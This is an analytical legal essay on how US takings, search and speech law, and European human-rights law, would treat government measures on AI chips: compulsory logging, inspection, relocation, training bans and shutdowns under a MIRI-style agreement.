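In April 1952, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills because he feared a strike would cut off supplies for the Korean War. The companies kept title, and their managers kept running the mills under government instructions. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Truman had no power to do this. No statute authorised the seizure, and Congress had rejected a similar power in 1947.

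Owners could bring the same challenge against a presidential order to move every large cluster into a monitored facility. A president might cite the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government direct scarce materials and facilities towards national defence, but using it to stop civilian training runs would be hard to justify. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court has also required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency makes decisions of great economic and political importance.

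Lawyers already argue that the government has exceeded its authority over chips. Section 232 of US trade law lets the president "adjust imports" to protect national security. An article in Lawfare argues that President Trump's tariff on Nvidia's H200 goes beyond this power, because it exempts virtually all chips for use in the United States and raises revenue from chips on their way to other countries. A similar argument could help developers who are suing Hill County, Texas, in federal court for $100 million over its moratorium on data centres. K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026) says their takings claims may attract the most attention, but suggests their best argument may be that a Texas county has no power to impose such rules.

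An act of Congress would remove this ground. A treaty alone might not, because many treaties have no effect in US courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out. A treaty also cannot override constitutional rights, as the Supreme Court made clear in *Reid v. Covert* (1957). If the United States joined an agreement like MIRI's, chip owners would keep all their other claims.

### Regulating property and taking it

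Federal rules once required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop for free so that a government committee could keep the market orderly. The share was 47 percent in 2002–2003 and 30 percent a year later. Marvin and Laura Horne refused to hand over any raisins and turned away the government trucks that came to collect them. The government fined them about $480,000, the market value of the missing raisins, plus a penalty of just over $200,000.

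In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government owes compensation when it takes movable goods, just as when it takes land. The Hornes could use the takings claim as a defence against their fine, instead of having to pay it first and sue for compensation afterwards. Chip owners might try the same defence if the government fined them for refusing to hand over their chips.

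The Court accepted that a limit on production could cost a grower as much as the seizure did. But the government would not automatically owe compensation for such a limit, because it would be a regulation. A government that wants to avoid paying therefore has a legal reason to leave chips with their owners and restrict how the owners use them.

Owners have the easiest case against outright confiscation, because the government must pay for property it confiscates. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, relies on this principle to oppose a proposal to take AI companies' stock for the public. It quotes Richard Epstein and Eduardo Peñalver, two takings scholars who agree on the principle although they disagree on most political and legal questions.

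Courts judge most restrictions on use by a test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). The owner of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower above the station, and the city refused because the building was a landmark. The Supreme Court found no taking. It considered how much the rule cost the owner, how far it interfered with the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and whether the government's action resembled an ordinary appropriation of property. Musser (2026) writes in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that the meaning of this last factor is often mysterious. The test gives judges wide discretion, and owners usually lose under it.

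Under an exception for land, the government normally has to pay the owner, without any weighing of factors, if a regulation removes all economically beneficial use of a plot. The Supreme Court set this rule in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), but added that owners of movable property should expect that new regulation might make it worthless.

### Compulsory logging

A rule that only required owners to record their own jobs would be an ordinary regulation, much like the duty to keep accounts for tax. Owners would have better arguments against equipment and inspectors in their buildings, and against demands to see the records.

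#### Equipment and access

*Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982) concerned a New York law that required a landlord to let a cable company attach a cable and small boxes to her building. The Supreme Court held that a permanent physical occupation of property is a taking, however small or useful to the public. But it also said that a state may require landlords to provide things the landlords would own, such as mailboxes and smoke detectors.

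A network tap that belongs to the inspectors and stays bolted to a company's rack therefore resembles the cable box. If the company had to buy and install the tap itself, it would be more like a smoke detector. Inspectors would prefer to own the tap to prevent tampering, but that would make the requirement more vulnerable in court. This may not matter much in practice, because the rent for the space the tap takes up would be tiny.

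Inspectors also need to enter data centres, and a right to do so at first sight resembles the one in the Supreme Court's *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021). That case concerned a California regulation that let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Court ruled six to three that this was a taking, even though the organisers were not there continuously.

However, the Supreme Court added that a government may demand access in exchange for certain benefits, so health and safety inspections will generally not be takings. Beveridge & Diamond's *Supreme Court Finds Fifth Amendment Taking in State Regulation Granting Access* reports that this was the majority's answer to the dissenters' concerns, since such access is typically a condition of a permit, licence or registration. Legal Planet's *Supreme Court Finds California Labor Access Regulation Works* (2021)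 still agrees with the dissent that many common environmental and health inspections may now be vulnerable to challenge.

Congress could reduce the risk by requiring a licence that is conditional on inspection. Owners would reply that using one's own property is not a benefit the government grants. The Court accepted that argument in *Horne*, where it held that selling raisins is an ordinary activity, so the government cannot demand part of the crop in exchange for permission to do it. It distinguished *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which a company had to submit data to get permission to sell pesticides.

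A court would have to decide whether running a cluster is more like selling raisins or selling pesticides. The government's comparison with pesticides is quite persuasive for a training run of 10^24 FLOP, if Congress has found that such runs could be catastrophic. It is less persuasive for a university that uses 400 chips to model the climate but falls under the MIRI draft because it owns more than 16. A licence requirement for large training runs would therefore be easier to defend than one for every covered cluster.

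#### Warrants

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. Justia's *Searches and Inspections in Noncriminal Cases* traces the modern law of inspections to two Supreme Court decisions of 1967, which generally require officials to get a warrant if they lack consent. An inspection warrant is easier to get than a criminal one because the official can show that the site is due for a visit under a neutral plan, such as a random sample, without having evidence of an offence. Inside Privacy's *US District Court for the Southern District of Texas Denies Use* describes a 2025 case in which a court refused to issue an inspection warrant for an immigration raid on a workplace because the government needed to meet the criminal standard.

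The Supreme Court allows warrantless inspections in closely regulated industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police inspected a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen vehicles. The Court upheld the search because the state had a substantial interest in preventing car theft, surprise visits were necessary, and the statute limited the inspections well enough to substitute for a warrant.

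Chip owners would probably rely on *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). The city required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand, and a hotelier who refused could go to jail. According to Inside Privacy's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Ordinance Authorizing Warrantless Searches of Hotel Records*, the Court struck down the ordinance because hotels had no chance to have a demand reviewed before they had to comply. The majority also refused to treat hotels as a closely regulated industry. The Court had recognised only four such industries: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a junkyard.

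Data centres are not on that list, and neither are hotels, which states have regulated for far longer. The government could argue that large-scale AI training poses a clear and significant risk to the public, which is what the Court found distinctive about those four industries. That argument would be much stronger if Congress first passed a detailed licensing law. A cautious legislator would provide for review anyway. A monthly audit leaves plenty of time for an owner to object to a judge, but a hearing during a training run could take up much of the 28 hours that a 10,000-chip site needs to reach 10^24 FLOP.

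Other arguments depend on who runs the chips. Under the third-party doctrine, the Constitution does not protect the privacy of information that people voluntarily give to someone else, as the Supreme Court held about dialled telephone numbers in 1979. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, concludes that cloud customers' usage logs are probably unprotected, since the provider already has them for its own business. Lu considers encrypted models and training data probably protected, because customers have deliberately kept the provider from seeing them.

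A company that runs its own data centre has not given its records to a provider, so this doctrine would not help the government get them. According to the Supreme Court's account, the appeals court in *Patel* treated the hotels' guest registers as the hotels' own business records, and police inspection of them without consent as a search. A company with its own data centre may therefore have a stronger Fourth Amendment claim over its records than Anthropic or OpenAI would have over the usage records of chips they rent.

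Lu also warns that a cloud provider can become an agent of the government if a law makes it search its customers' data. The provider would then need a warrant or an exception, as the police would. A duty to report a training run the provider already knows about probably would not make it a government agent, but a duty to search encrypted workloads might.

#### Speech and trade secrets

The First Amendment limits what the government can force companies to say. Courts are lenient about required disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, and Lu thinks reports of how much compute a job used and when it ran would qualify. Requiring a provider to state whether a model could help hackers would compel an opinion, which courts review more strictly. Lu argues that forcing a company to write software that breaks its own encryption would probably be unconstitutional compelled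 speech. Others think such software is too functional to count as speech, and the courts did not settle the question in Apple's 2016 dispute with the FBI over a locked iPhone. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (2024), Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio expect companies to raise similar objections to monitoring firmware on chips. They recommend that the firmware collect only limited information, such as snapshots of weights or whether a run passed a compute threshold, and not the training data.

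Disclosing a company's trade secrets can also take its property. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property under the Fifth Amendment. A federal agency had promised for some years to keep pesticide companies' data confidential, so it had to compensate them if it used data submitted in that period to approve competitors' products. The companies had no claim over data they had submitted without such a promise.

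Musser thinks AI companies are unusually likely to bring such cases. Copyright probably does not cover model weights, because a mathematical process produces them without a human author, and patents rarely cover them either. Trade secrecy is often the only protection left, and publication destroys it. In December 2025, xAI sued California over a law that makes developers publish a high-level description of their training data. A court refused to block the law in March 2026 because xAI had not shown that the disclosures threatened any actual secret. xAI appealed.

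The logging scheme in which inspectors receive only hashes would be much safer from legal challenge than California's approach, because nothing becomes public. It could still fail in court if inspectors leaked what they saw during an investigation. Musser recommends letting companies use arbitration to value any lost trade secrets. The Supreme Court approved such a procedure in *Monsanto*, whereas an appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law on tobacco ingredients that offered no compensation.

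### How US law handles inspectors at chemical plants

The United States already admits foreign inspectors to private industrial sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, an international organisation in The Hague inspects plants whose chemicals could be used to make chemical weapons. Congress passed a law in 1998 to make these inspections comply with the Constitution.

Officials first ask the plant's owner for consent. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government needs an administrative warrant from a judge. Another country can request a "challenge inspection" if it suspects a violation, and if the owner refuses that inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. The law protects confidential business information, and an owner can sue the United States for compensation if an inspector's actions take its property.

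A chip agreement could copy nearly all of this, which weakens any claim that international inspection is inherently unconstitutional. But chemical inspectors make short visits, while the MIRI draft would allow some inspectors to stay permanently. A challenge inspection of a data centre could also face legal problems if the suspicion rested on another country's secret intelligence, which a judge might not be able to examine. And the 1998 law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, an exception China would be very unlikely to accept for the largest American data centres.

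### A ban on large training runs with the chips left in place

The best precedent for the government is *Andrus v. Allard* (1979). Federal bird-protection laws banned the sale of eagle feathers, including those in artefacts that dealers had legally acquired before the laws existed. The dealers could still keep the artefacts, give them away or charge people to look at them. The Supreme Court found no taking, even though selling was the most profitable use, because the dealers did not have to surrender anything and losing one traditional property right does not always amount to a taking. A federal appeals court followed the decision in a similar case, which the Environmental Law Reporter (2002) summarises.

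An owner under a training ban would keep more than the dealers did, because it could still sell its chips. It would lose one use of them, though that may be the use it bought them for.

Courts have upheld regulations that caused owners heavy losses without compensation. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), the Supreme Court upheld a Los Angeles ban on brickmaking that reduced the value of one owner's land from $800,000 to $60,000, a loss of 92.5 percent. If a company paid $310 million for 10,000 H100s and a ban halved their resale value, it would probably have to bear the $155 million loss itself under these precedents. It could not easily add the profits it had expected from its next model to its claim, because the Court in *Andrus* regarded lost future profits as a weak basis for a takings claim.

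A developer's best reply would be that it bought specialised machines for a purpose that no US law prohibited, and borrowed billions expecting this to continue. The government could answer that AI companies have known about proposed limits for years, and that some of their leaders have called for regulation. Expecting to remain free of regulation will probably become less reasonable as more AI laws pass. The government would also have a better case if the ban took effect gradually or exempted runs already under way.

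A comparable argument arose when Congress told TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app or face a US ban. In *TakeTok*, Marien (2025) argues that courts should judge such a ban under the *Penn Central* takings test and that the government owes no compensation. The parent company could avoid the ban by selling TikTok, whereas a limit on training would still apply to whoever bought the chips.

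Owners could also claim that training a model is a form of expression. US courts have treated some computer code as speech since the 1990s, though Lu notes that many distinguish expressive code from code that only performs a function. A limit on the number of operations applies whatever the model outputs, which helps the government's case. The MIRI draft's restrictions on AI research are easier to challenge on these grounds, especially if they stop researchers from publishing or discussing methods.

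### Forced relocation to another building

Relocation gives owners their best takings claim. The dealers in *Andrus* lost partly because they kept their feathers and nobody physically restrained them. The university with 400 H100s would keep title to its chips but lose possession of them, perhaps permanently. In *Loretto* and *Horne*, the Supreme Court considered the rights to possess, use and dispose of property, and relocation affects all three.

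The Court has also found a taking where the owner kept title. In May 1943, the US government took control of coal mines to prevent a wartime strike. The Pewee Coal Company still owned its mine, and its managers still ran it, but as agents of the government. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Court held that this was a taking and that the government had to cover losses from wage changes it had imposed. If officials assigned chips to particular sites and directed the firms that ran them, the owners could argue that their position was like Pewee's.

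The government would argue that it was only regulating storage. A company with explosives may have to keep them in an approved magazine, and this is not considered a taking. The comparison is strongest if the owner can choose among competing data centres, sign its own contract, visit the chips and move them to another approved site. It is much weaker if the state picks the building and forbids the owner to move the chips. Giving the owner remote access would not settle whether there was a taking. The Hornes kept a right to any net proceeds from their raisins, and the Court counted that towards the compensation due but held that there was still a taking.

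Moving chips by force could also be a seizure under the Fourth Amendment. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* defines a seizure of property as a meaningful interference with a person's possession of it. In *Soldal v. Cook County* (1992), the Supreme Court found a seizure where deputies helped a landlord tow away a family's mobile home. Seizing chips would be lawful if it was reasonable, which would depend heavily on whether a statute authorized it and whether the owner received notice and a hearing.

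Just compensation is normally the property's market value at the time of the taking. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, the university's 400 chips would be worth roughly $12 million new and less after some years of use. If the government took possession of the chips but not ownership, a court might instead award their rental value, reduced for the access the university kept. The draft agreement lets governments choose whether to compensate owners, but a US court might require compensation for relocation. Buying the chips at a site with 100,000 of them would cost about $3.1 billion at the same price, which is another reason to leave the largest data centres where they are.

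### A complete shutdown

Suppose inspectors decide they cannot tell what a site is computing and order the owner to switch off every chip. The owner keeps the machines in its own building, so *Horne* does not obviously apply, but the owner can no longer do anything useful with them.

A wartime case supports the government. In 1942, it ordered non-essential gold mines to close so that their workers and equipment would go to mines producing more important metals. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Supreme Court denied the mine owners compensation because officials had not occupied the mines or taken possession of the equipment. In *Pewee Coal*, by contrast, the government had taken possession of a mine to keep it open, and the owner received compensation.

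Under this precedent, an order to turn off the chips would be safer in court than sending inspectors to lock the room and hold the keys. Owners could call the locked room a physical appropriation, even though the economic effect would be the same. Inspectors would still prefer to lock the room, because an owner that controls the switch can turn the chips back on.

Owners could also invoke the *Lucas* rule on total loss of use. The government would respond that the rule covers land, and that the Court in *Lucas* warned owners of movable goods that new regulation might make their property worthless. But that warning referred to goods whose only productive use is sale or manufacture for sale, and companies buy chips to run them. Lower courts disagree about how far the rule extends. In the tobacco case that Musser describes, one judge in the majority applied it to trade secrets and the other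 would have limited it to land.

The length of a shutdown would also matter. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, in part because the land would recover its value afterwards. Chips lose value much faster than land. After three years without power, they would be well behind newer models. The MIRI agreement might last for decades, and by then they would be scrap. An owner could reasonably argue that even a temporary shutdown had destroyed its investment.

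The government has a further defence in an emergency. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court refused compensation to oil companies whose Manila depots the US Army had destroyed as Japanese troops approached. This defence might also cover a shutdown during an AI-driven cyberattack. It is weaker when the emergency lasts for years and officials have had time to arrange payment.

### The strongest case on each side

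Owners would do best to challenge relocation, permanent inspection and shutdown together. They bought their chips legally, and the government would move them, let officials from a rival country inspect them, restrict their sale and perhaps turn them off. The Supreme Court wrote in *Armstrong v. United States* (1960) that the Fifth Amendment bars the government from forcing some people alone to bear burdens that the public as a whole should bear. If everyone benefits from delaying superintelligence, the owners could ask why a few hundred chip owners should bear that burden.

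The government would answer that the owners create the danger. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court let Kansas ban brewing without compensating brewery owners, reasoning that nobody has a right to use property in ways the legislature has found harmful to the public. Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10 percent. Judges could defer to Congress on national security without accepting that figure.

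*Mugler* is a strong answer to the owners' complaint when it comes from companies training the most powerful models, but a weaker one when it comes from a university that must move its chips only because inspectors cannot check them where they are. A statute that paid for relocation but not for the loss of forbidden training runs would follow the cases fairly closely. It would also give owners little reason to sue over relocation, the part of the scheme they are most likely to challenge successfully.

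### Property whose owner and user have different rights

European nuclear law separates ownership of nuclear fuel from the right to use it. Under the Euratom Treaty of 1957, the European Atomic Energy Community owns special fissile materials, such as plutonium and enriched uranium, in its member states. A power company that has properly acquired the material has an unlimited right to use and consume it, subject to rules on safeguards and health.

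The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 reserved ownership of fissionable material for the United States government. Congress permitted private ownership in 1964, but companies still needed a licence to possess the material. This change altered who carried the cost and financial risk but left the safety controls in place. It supports the view that governments could control the use of chips without owning them.

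Radio is a more familiar example. Anybody can buy a transmitter, but under the Communications Act of 1934 the owner needs a licence or an exemption to broadcast with it. The licence gives the holder the right to use a frequency for a limited time, but not ownership of it. If an owner fails to get a licence, nobody would say that the government has taken the transmitter.

The comparisons with broadcasting and plutonium licences have limits. Broadcasters would make their shared spectrum useless if they all transmitted at once, but a training run in Texas does not interfere with one in Ohio. Plutonium is dangerous wherever it is, while the same chip can run a weather forecast or train a forbidden model. Both licensing systems also grew up with their industries, whereas a chip licence would apply to equipment that companies had already bought. The comparisons show that the law already requires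 some owners to get a licence to use their own property, but they do not settle whether owners who bought chips before the rule deserve compensation.

### European human-rights law

The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 states, protects the possessions of companies as well as individuals. Its first protocol distinguishes depriving someone of property from controlling how it is used. A state may do either if it acts by law, in the public interest, and strikes a fair balance between the interests of the community and those of the owner. A state that deprives an owner of property must normally pay compensation reasonably related to the property's value. When a state only controls use, compensation is one factor among several in judging the balance, and failing to pay it does not by itself violate the convention.

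The European Court of Human Rights classifies more measures as controls on the use of property than a US court probably would. In *Air Canada v. United Kingdom* (1995), British customs officers found cannabis on an airliner worth more than £60 million, seized the aircraft, and returned it the same day for a payment of £50,000. The court treated even this seizure as a control on use and found no violation.

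In Europe, a training ban would almost certainly count as control of use. An order to keep chips in an approved building might too, if the owner kept title and some real use of the chips. A permanent shutdown is harder to classify, because a restriction that leaves an owner with nothing of value can amount to deprivation in practice. The court gives governments wide discretion over economic policy, so owners would have to show that their burden was excessive.

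Suppose Norway joined an agreement like MIRI's and ordered the company with 2,000 second-hand H100s to move them. The company could challenge the order in Norwegian courts and then at the European Court of Human Rights. An American judge might first ask whether Norway had physically appropriated the chips. At the European court, the company's chances would depend more on how long it went without the chips, whether it could still run its customers' jobs, what compensation Norway offered and whether a less intrusive form of monitoring would have worked.
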